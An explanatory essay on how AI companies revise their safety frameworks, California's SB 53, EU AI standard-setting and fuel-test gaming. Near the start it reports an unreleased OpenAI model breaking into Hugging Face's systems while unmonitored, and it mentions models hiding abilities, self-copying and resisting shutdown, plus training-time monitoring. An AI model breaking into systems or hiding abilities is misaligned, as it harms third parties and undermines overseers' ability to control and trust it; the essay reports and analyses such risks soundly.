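OpenAI's model Astra went through the whole process in 2026. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, which a model meets if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

In August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might meet this threshold and paused work on it. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The company now requires monitoring whenever it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, the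 stage in which a model learns from rewards. The monitoring checks the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one), is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds about 20 percent to the computing needed.

After further tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The company said that releasing the model would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and made the decision. Still, it accepted a delay and a large computing bill, which is decent evidence that a company's own threshold can affect what it does.

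### The main revisions

Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy and Google DeepMind four. These are some of the more important changes:

| Date | Company | Earlier rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full evaluations at least every three months | At least every six months |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Release no model above "medium" risk | May release a "high" risk model with enough safeguards |
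| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard leaves out only the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders | Leaves out all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | No category for manipulation | Adds harmful manipulation, and the risk of a model resisting shutdown |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pause if adequate safeguards are not ready | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
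| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Lower security bar for models open to misuse | Adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Unclear whether AI assistance counts if overall progress stays steady | It does not count |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Monitoring during training not compulsory | Compulsory for the most capable models |

A company may change a rule because the rule measured the wrong thing or because obeying it would have been expensive, and the announcement will sound much the same either way. A change is less suspicious if no model is close to the threshold. The company would provide stronger evidence by applying both the old and new rules to the same models and publishing both results. Internal records from before the change would be better still, as they were in the tobacco cases.

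### Anthropic's missed deadlines and insiders

The first row of the table came out of a review in which Anthropic admitted breaking some of its own rules. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to give the required warning when a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) away from the danger level. It had also replaced some of the tasks named in the policy. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk.

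The new version doubled the interval and replaced the factor of six with an informal estimate. Anthropic explained that the three-month deadline had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate such a safety margin with confidence. Both reasons are believable, and a three-day delay is too short to suggest that the old deadline was very burdensome. But when a company fails to meet a rule and then relaxes it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the rule was bad. Better evaluations after the change would support Anthropic's explanation.

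The May 2025 change is more awkward because of its timing. On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the security part of its ASL-3 standard, a set of safeguards for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Eight days later it applied the standard to a model for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that criminals were more likely to jailbreak the model than to steal it, and that the few employees capable of theft made little difference to the risk. That argument may be right. It would also help to know whether Anthropic's security already met the older wording, because in that case the change was a clarification.

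### Persuasion

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger in April 2025. Its recent models had by then risen to "medium" in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the old rules, a "high" rating would have blocked release. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its terms of service, restrictions on political campaigning and monitoring of how people used its models (Fortune, 2025). The same update also added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities.

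The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the new framework covered only specific, named dangers that OpenAI could measure. The difficulty of measuring persuasion may be a fair reason to remove its score, but it doesn't make the danger smaller. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, meaning a model so persuasive that it could change users' beliefs (Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The two companies reached opposite conclusions about the same risk, so OpenAI's decision can't have been a simple correction that any expert would make. An internal forecast that the next model would score "high" would suggest that OpenAI had moved the target, but nobody outside the company seems to have seen such a forecast.

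The same update changed OpenAI's release rule. The new wording gives OpenAI more room to release a model with dangerous abilities, and the decision depends more on its own judgement of the safeguards. The change may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI could have described a dangerous model with strong safeguards as a medium risk under the old rule.

### When a rival does not follow

OpenAI also wrote that it might "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It set conditions for doing so, including a public announcement. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the clause to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

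Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), presents the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that the original policy had committed the company to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

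Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen". It now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has a clear lead, and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
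- All competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic's are weaker.

This leaves out what seems the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then. Its board and a separate oversight trust must approve any decision that relies on the argument that its models add little to the risk others already create.

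The change is better described as moving a target because meeting it could hurt the company than as correcting a bad measure, since the dangerous capabilities stayed much the same and the promised response got weaker. Anthropic stated this reason openly, and it may be a good one. Honest amplifier makers had the same problem, and an AI company could lose far more by pausing. But if every company makes its safeguards depend on its rivals', one careless release could weaken all of them. Google DeepMind's policy is more modest on this point. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, the policy states that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them widely.

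In exchange for the weaker promise, Anthropic began to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. METR (2026) found that the first report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse. A policy that replaces fixed rules with arguments needs somebody who can reject a bad argument, and METR can criticise Anthropic but can't stop a release.

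### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The most disputed threshold concerns AI that does AI research. In February 2026, shortly before rewriting this threshold, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed it. The current version is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could greatly speed up progress.

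The second route requires a doubling. Let *r* be the rate of progress, on a scale where equal steps stand for equal multiplications of effective compute. Then Anthropic must observe or expect

$$r \ge 2 \times \max(r_{\text{expected}},\, r_{\text{fastest}})$$

where the two rates on the right are the one it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so a doubled rate means two such years in one, or 81-fold growth.

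The July 2026 revision dealt with a case where progress would have slowed without AI. Suppose growth would have fallen from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI assistance keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might stay steady.

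That correction seems reasonable on paper, but it took effect on 8 July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already over the threshold. The review agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to AI. Other researchers can't check the estimate properly, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

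*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for its planned stock market listing. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

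Anthropic declared its threshold met on the basis of a forecast, which a company trying to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to do. But crossing it had also become less burdensome. Crossing it now triggers an outside review if Anthropic redacts important parts of a risk report, and activates the company's promises to delay, which depend on what competitors are doing. It doesn't by itself require a pause. Companies that sell shares also face legal risks if they leave important facts out of a prospectus, which may have encouraged candour.

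### Tighter rules

Google DeepMind's changes have mostly made its framework stricter. Besides the higher security bar, the April 2026 version added a set of capability levels and a section on governance. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the update but called the governance section thin, and objected that the framework still relied on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability. Adding a category requires little of Google until a model reaches its threshold, so how strict the additions are in practice will depend on what Google does then.

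OpenAI's compulsory monitoring is stronger evidence of good faith because the company has to pay for it now, but it came after an embarrassing breach. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the whole Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer suited its models. A day earlier, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) had covered a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

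### A law that enforces what companies write

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law counts a developer as large if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

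SB 53 lets each company set its own danger thresholds and raise them later, as long as it explains why, so the law mainly punishes companies for not following their own written policies. This is still useful because a company with a purely voluntary policy could quietly ignore a rule, and now it at least has to announce the change. But the risk of fines also gives companies a reason to commit to less.

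Companies can limit that risk by writing a separate document for the law. OpenAI (2026) published one in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers the EU's code of practice for AI models, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider internal practices. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents, so it can change its voluntary policy without the same legal consequences, as long as the legal documents stay the same. The law seems to have made OpenAI stricter in one respect. Its new framework includes harmful manipulation as a risk category, a year after the company dropped persuasion from its own list.

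### Computing power as a legal proxy

SB 53 uses training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, as a proxy for dangerous ability. Compute is useful because a company can estimate it before training starts, when the model can't yet be tested. The law counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

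Training compute is already becoming a less reliable proxy for capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that this figure includes the later stages of training, so it covers roughly what the law counts. A reply in the same thread points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

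If even one of Anthropic's models crossed the threshold, the company remains covered and must keep a framework. But the duty to publish a safety report with each new release applies only to models above the threshold, so a very capable model below it could legally be released without a report, although Anthropic publishes such reports anyway.

The reason for the slippage is that developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation:

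$$\text{effective compute} = \text{operations} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations when the law took effect would need about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year later and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> the year after. Models just below the fixed legal threshold would therefore become more capable each year.

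This looks like drift, because computing power is expensive and companies would try to save it even without a law. Kaplan also wrote that many of the models used considerably less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a company dodging the law would have little reason to stay far below the threshold. Training runs that ended just below it would be more suspicious, as would moving work to activities that the law doesn't mention, such as using another model to produce training data. California has at least planned for drift, because SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

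OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies base common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. For a text of *N* tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing power, so it would correct the fault in the legal threshold. Each company would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan is interested in shared limits and published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, but he warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for one. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later and teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.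 A company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable afterwards.

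## Who writes the official AI standards, and what force do they have?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage risks, use suitable training data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act doesn't define how much bias is too much or what level of accuracy is appropriate. European standards are supposed to fill in these details, and many of the people who write the standards work for companies that will have to follow them. The Commission could have written the details itself, as it did with the class limits on the data centre label.

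### From a request to a legal presumption

A harmonised standard for AI goes through six steps:

1. The European Commission sends a request to one or more of the three official European standards bodies. In May 2023 it asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten aspects of AI.
2. A committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the text. Its experts meet in five working groups and try to reach a consensus.
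3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to a public enquiry. Anyone may comment, through the standards institute of their own country.
4. The national institutes vote on the final text.
5. Commission officials check the standard against the Act and the request. If they are satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
6. The presumption of conformity then applies to systems that follow the standard.

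The third European body, ETSI, got no request. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), the EU reportedly thought that American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance with the law another way, but few will want the extra work and uncertainty. For most high-risk systems the company also carries out the assessment itself, and in practice it will use the standard as its checklist. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and under the Act an authority can still order a company to fix a system that complies with the rules but endangers people's health, safety or rights. A member state or the European Parliament can also object to a standard, and the Commission may then withdraw it.

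The European Commission's own check could be the strongest safeguard. The Commission described a trial run of it in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In the trial, held a year earlier, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The officials' checklist required that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests be reproducible. Amplifier makers exploited that kind of room when they chose their own test conditions. Seven officials also follow JTC 21's work as non-voting observers.

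If a standard isn't good enough, the Commission can write "common specifications" to replace it. In February it had no plans to do so, though it was worried about delays and said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### Missed deadlines

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, and JTC 21 missed both dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the missing standards were one reason legislators postponed the high-risk rules this year. The rules for uses such as hiring and education were to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

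JTC 21 has finished one harmonised standard so far, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026. The other standards were still in development then. The presumption of conformity therefore covers only one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and that requirement doesn't apply yet.

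CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) covers two decisions that their technical board made in autumn 2025 to help JTC 21 deliver its standards. One shortcut lets a standard skip the final vote if the national institutes have already approved it at the enquiry stage. This saves months, but it also removes a chance to object to late changes. The Commission wants faster work in every field. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for a standard from six years to four, which is still a long time in AI.

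### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to make one. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others described as taking part, and added a few from conference pages and similar sources. It found 143:

| Who they represent | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
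| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55 percent for corporate interests includes consultancies as well as companies. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. More than half worked for European firms, most of which had one representative each.

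This count is rough. The Commission put the membership at more than 200, so the search missed at least 50 or 60 people. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises their membership, which seems optimistic, because a consultant has more to gain from advertising it than a civil servant does. The group is also openly critical of the arrangement. Its press release for the study, *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), quotes its campaigner Bram Vranken calling the decision to delegate AI policy to a private body "deeply problematic".

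The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged the main finding, that industry experts were in the majority, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. But by February 2026 the Commission was citing a newer survey by a JTC 21 task group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

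The two counts may not conflict. If the survey counted self-employed consultants as independents, that could explain much of the difference. In the campaigners' table, 62 percent of the members either don't work directly for a company or work for one that sells only advice. Whether a consultant should count as industry depends on who is paying, and consultants on the committee don't have to declare their clients.

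Counting committee members may also be the wrong way to measure influence. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. A draft often starts as an empty page and a call for contributions, which favours companies that already have an internal policy to submit. A multinational can also join the national institute of every country where it has a branch. One expert described hearing people from seven countries make the same point and then discovering that "they all have the same line manager".

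The national committees matter because the national institutes have the votes. Corporate interests made up 56 percent of the French committee, 50 percent of the British and 58 percent of the Dutch. Civil society had two of the 89 British members. Microsoft employees regularly led the delegations of Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom, although a delegation leader must present the position the national committee agreed on.

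International committees seem to be even less balanced. A 2004 study of ISO standards, which the campaigners cite, found that industry and consultants made up half the participants and NGOs 3 percent. Those figures are old, but people who work at both levels said the international AI committee consists almost entirely of large technology companies. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international ones. Tobacco companies had influenced EU rules by a similar route, through ISO's tobacco committee.

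### What it costs to take part

Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel bills, and national institutes charge membership fees. The time required is probably the bigger burden. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that collecting her members' comments while also attending the meetings was a full-time job. Someone from another nonprofit needed nine months just to get access to the documents. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said a group that also wants to influence the international drafts would need to double its resources.

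EU law gives some help. The 2012 regulation on standards guarantees a role for organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers, and the EU pays them to take part:

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 |
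| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

These grants cover standards in every field, so the trade unions' money has to cover everything from AI to machinery. The organisations have no vote, and an official evaluation found that long procedures and the expense of taking part still held them back, even though EU funding offset most of their costs.

They do have some influence, though. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. SBS chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important. ANEC has experts in all the working groups. The European Commission says that many more legal and human rights experts take part than in its other product safety work. This is plausible, since harmonised standards had never dealt explicitly with fundamental rights before.

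Corporate Europe Observatory wants the European Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that sells AI, along with its expertise. That is a good argument against excluding companies but a poor one against making consultants name their clients, which wouldn't exclude anyone. On the idea of publishing members' names, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

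### Good procedures and bad products

The hardest fight in JTC 21 was over ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It is a management-system standard, so to earn a certificate, a company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. A performance standard instead sets a result the product must reach, whatever procedures the company uses.

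An invented company that sells software for screening job applicants shows the difference. It has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. Its staff test the software on 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 equally qualified women, and it accepts 600 of the men and 360 of the women:

$$\frac{360/1000}{600/1000} = 0.60$$

Suppose a company's software gives a qualified woman 60 percent of a qualified man's chance of being selected. The staff record this, a manager decides that the risk to the company is tolerable because customers are happy, and an auditor confirms that everyone followed the procedure. The company could keep its certificate while the software kept rejecting women. A performance standard that required the ratio of women's chances to men's to be at least 0.9, say, would keep the product off the market until the company fixed it. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who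 took part in standard-setting for a long time, made the same point about the standards Corporate Europe Observatory studied, saying that a company "can tick all the boxes" and "the harm may still be there".

The manager's reasoning in that example fits the way ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk. The European Commission objected that ISO means risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risk to people's health, safety and rights. An expert on both the European and the international committee said the ISO definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. Changing a definition in this way can turn a bad result into a good one, although ISO had defined risk this way long before the AI Act and probably didn't do so for that purpose.

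According to the same expert, American companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 also became JTC 21's editor for the quality management standard. The argument delayed the work by more than a year. Some of the campaigners' interviewees suspected the companies of stalling but offered no proof, and delay also has a disadvantage for companies, because it leaves them without guidance on how to comply.

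The companies didn't get what they wanted. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the Act, and the EU now has EN 18286 instead. So a committee with many industry members can produce a standard that differs from what the biggest ones asked for, at least when a public authority has to approve it.

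EN 18286 is still mostly about how a company organises its work, because the Act itself requires makers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system. A company that follows the standard is not presumed to have suitable data or an accurate product. Other standards have to cover data and accuracy, and the test of JTC 21 will be whether those standards set any results that products must achieve. JTC 21's former chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

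There are good reasons for standards to specify procedures instead of numbers. The same procedure can work for a hiring tool and a medical scanner, while a ratio such as 0.9 would make no sense for the scanner. Many AI harms have no agreed measure, and a fixed number gives companies something to game, as the tar limit did. But a procedure works only if the people who follow it want to find faults and fix them.

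### Can the public read the standards?

CEN and CENELEC's national members sell standards, which helps pay for the work. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The nonprofits lost in the EU's General Court, but on 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for them in case C-588/21 P. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, so there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Under the tobacco judgment of April 2026, access must also be free.

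The 2024 ruling helps people read a standard after it is finished. The European Commission interprets the ruling to apply only once a reference to the standard appears in the Official Journal. Under that interpretation, the public can now request EN 18286, but not the drafts, minutes or members' contributions that led to it. The Commission also says it doesn't hold most of those documents and can't see who employs the experts on the committee's online platform.

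CEN and CENELEC answered the Ombudsman's questions in an annex to the Commission's reply. They pointed to their public enquiry and to efforts beyond what was usual for other standards, including a website, a LinkedIn group and the newsletter on inclusiveness, which had about 500 subscribers. Under their rules, however, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wasn't satisfied. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

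Her argument seems stronger. Some confidentiality helps experts speak freely and change their minds, but a list of members and their employers wouldn't reveal what anyone said. Without that list, an outsider who reads a suspiciously lenient clause can't find out whose product it suits.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

None of these standards covers the models behind chatbots. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. It relies instead on a code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the most capable models, which the Act treats as a possible "systemic risk".

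Independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several other academics, drafted the code. Nearly 1,000 organisations and people asked to take part, but the companies that make the models had separate workshops with the chairs that other groups could not attend. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that large technology companies enjoyed "structural advantages from early on in the process". The complaint about access is fair, but people without a product to sell drafted the code, which is not true of JTC 21's standards.

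Under the safety chapter, a company must test its model with methods that are at least state of the art. Testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and check whether it is hiding abilities. The company must normally also let qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or it has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. These requirements address some faults in current safety tests, such as weak effort by testers and evaluation awareness.

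The code doesn't set a common pass mark. Each company defines its own levels of risk, decides which it will accept, and explains its choice to the Commission's AI Office. The code therefore gives official backing to company safety frameworks. Much of the code is also about organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a commitment under which companies must divide up four kinds of responsibility for risk, provide enough staff, money and computing power for them, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

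Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show in its own way that it does.

Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show compliance, but not a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can provide. The European Parliament's briefing notes that the Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard. The legal difference may therefore matter little until a case reaches court.

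The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Questioning is a mild first step, but the Commission can now ask a company that writes its own thresholds why it chose them.

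### American guidance

US federal law has no equivalent of the presumption of conformity for AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, publishes guidance that companies may use or ignore. Its best-known AI guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, describes how an organisation should identify, measure and manage risks. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets no minimum level of safety for products.

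The agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, has moved closer to testing. In January 2026 it published a draft guide to running automated benchmarks on language models, from choosing a benchmark that suits the question to analysing and reporting the results. If companies followed this advice, their scores would be easier to compare and check, but the guide doesn't set a passing score. In February CAISI started an initiative on standards for AI agents. The initiative leaves most of the drafting to industry and supports that work with research on security and on ways to identify an agent.

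Voluntary guidance can gain legal force when a law refers to it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account in their safety frameworks. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, went further. It gave companies a defence in court if they had found and fixed a violation and also followed either NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that the European Commission had judged unsuitable for its own law.

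## How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The history so far suggests an argument about AI safety:

1. Firms that write their own metric choose a proxy that is convenient for them.
2. Competition turns the metric into a target.
3. Once it is a target, the score parts from the metric's purpose.
4. AI safety metrics arise in the same way.
5. So AI safety scores will part from safety unless something prevents it.

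The claim about convenience is too strong. SPEC's founders took the trouble to collect real programs. Public authorities also choose convenient proxies. The FTC built its cigarette test on puff settings that tobacco chemists had published thirty years earlier. If official tests fail in the same way as industry ones, industry authorship can't be the main cause. Car tests are a good way to check this, because governments set them in law and researchers have fuel records from millions of cars.

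### The same test with a bigger reward

Until 2017, carmakers in the EU measured fuel consumption with the New European Driving Cycle, a procedure specified in European law. According to DieselNet, the car first stands for at least six hours at 20 to 30 °C, then runs on rollers through four rounds of simulated city driving and one of faster driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2016), a research organisation, pointed out that the procedure dates from the 1980s and that its designers did not originally intend it to measure fuel consumption. So in this case, regulators had chosen the convenient proxy.

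Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the official figures with the fuel that 266,000 drivers, mostly of company cars, bought in the Netherlands. If *r* is a car's actual consumption and *l* its official rating, the gap is

$$d = \frac{r-l}{l}$$

The average gap between official and actual fuel consumption was around 12 percent for the oldest cars in the data and almost 55 percent for models released in 2014. The official average fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, but actual consumption fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 percent of the apparent improvement since the EU began regulating emissions was false.

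The reward for a good test result had grown, while the test itself had hardly changed. For roughly a decade, carmakers had used the ratings in advertising and on labels, and the gap had stayed small and fairly stable. In 2007 the EU announced limits on the average emissions of each carmaker's new cars, and several countries then began to tax cars by their official emissions. Carmakers that left their model ranges unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

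Carmakers had many ways to respond. They could remove mirrors and optional equipment from the test car, tape over its seams and overinflate its tyres. The laboratories that ran the tests were independent, but the carmakers paid them.

This was not a clean experiment, because the policy arrived gradually and affected every carmaker, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Still, the gap grew for all the large brands at about the same time, and it grew even after Reynaert and Sallee accounted for the model, distance driven and driving conditions.

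Ordinary competition for customers seems to have done little damage, and taxes and fines did much more. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, regulation roughly tripled what a single firm gained by gaming while its rivals stayed honest. Little currently depends on an AI safety grade such as AILuminate's, so companies' good behaviour towards it now is weak evidence of how they would behave if a licence or a large contract depended on it.

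### A better test helps, for a while

Official fuel figures also went wrong by very different amounts in different countries. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2017), in *From Laboratory to Road International*, estimated these average gaps for 2014:

| Official figure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Japan | 46% |
| EU | 37% |
| United States, for the limits on carmakers | 31% |
| China | 25% |
| United States, for the label that buyers see | 3% |

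The EU's gap is smaller here than in the Dutch study partly because company cars tend to have larger gaps than private ones. Both American figures come from government test procedures. The label figure uses five driving cycles and the other uses two, and American regulators correct the cruder two-cycle figure before estimating what their limits will achieve. Tietge and colleagues also attribute the slower growth of the American gap to independent retesting and penalties.

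The EU began replacing its test in 2017. Governments and carmakers had developed the new one together in a United Nations forum, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *International Test Cycles for Emissions and Fuel Economy*. The new test was nevertheless much more realistic. In *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) used fuel records that German drivers had posted online and found that, for cars registered in 2018, the average gap was 30 percent under the old test and about 8 percent under the new one.

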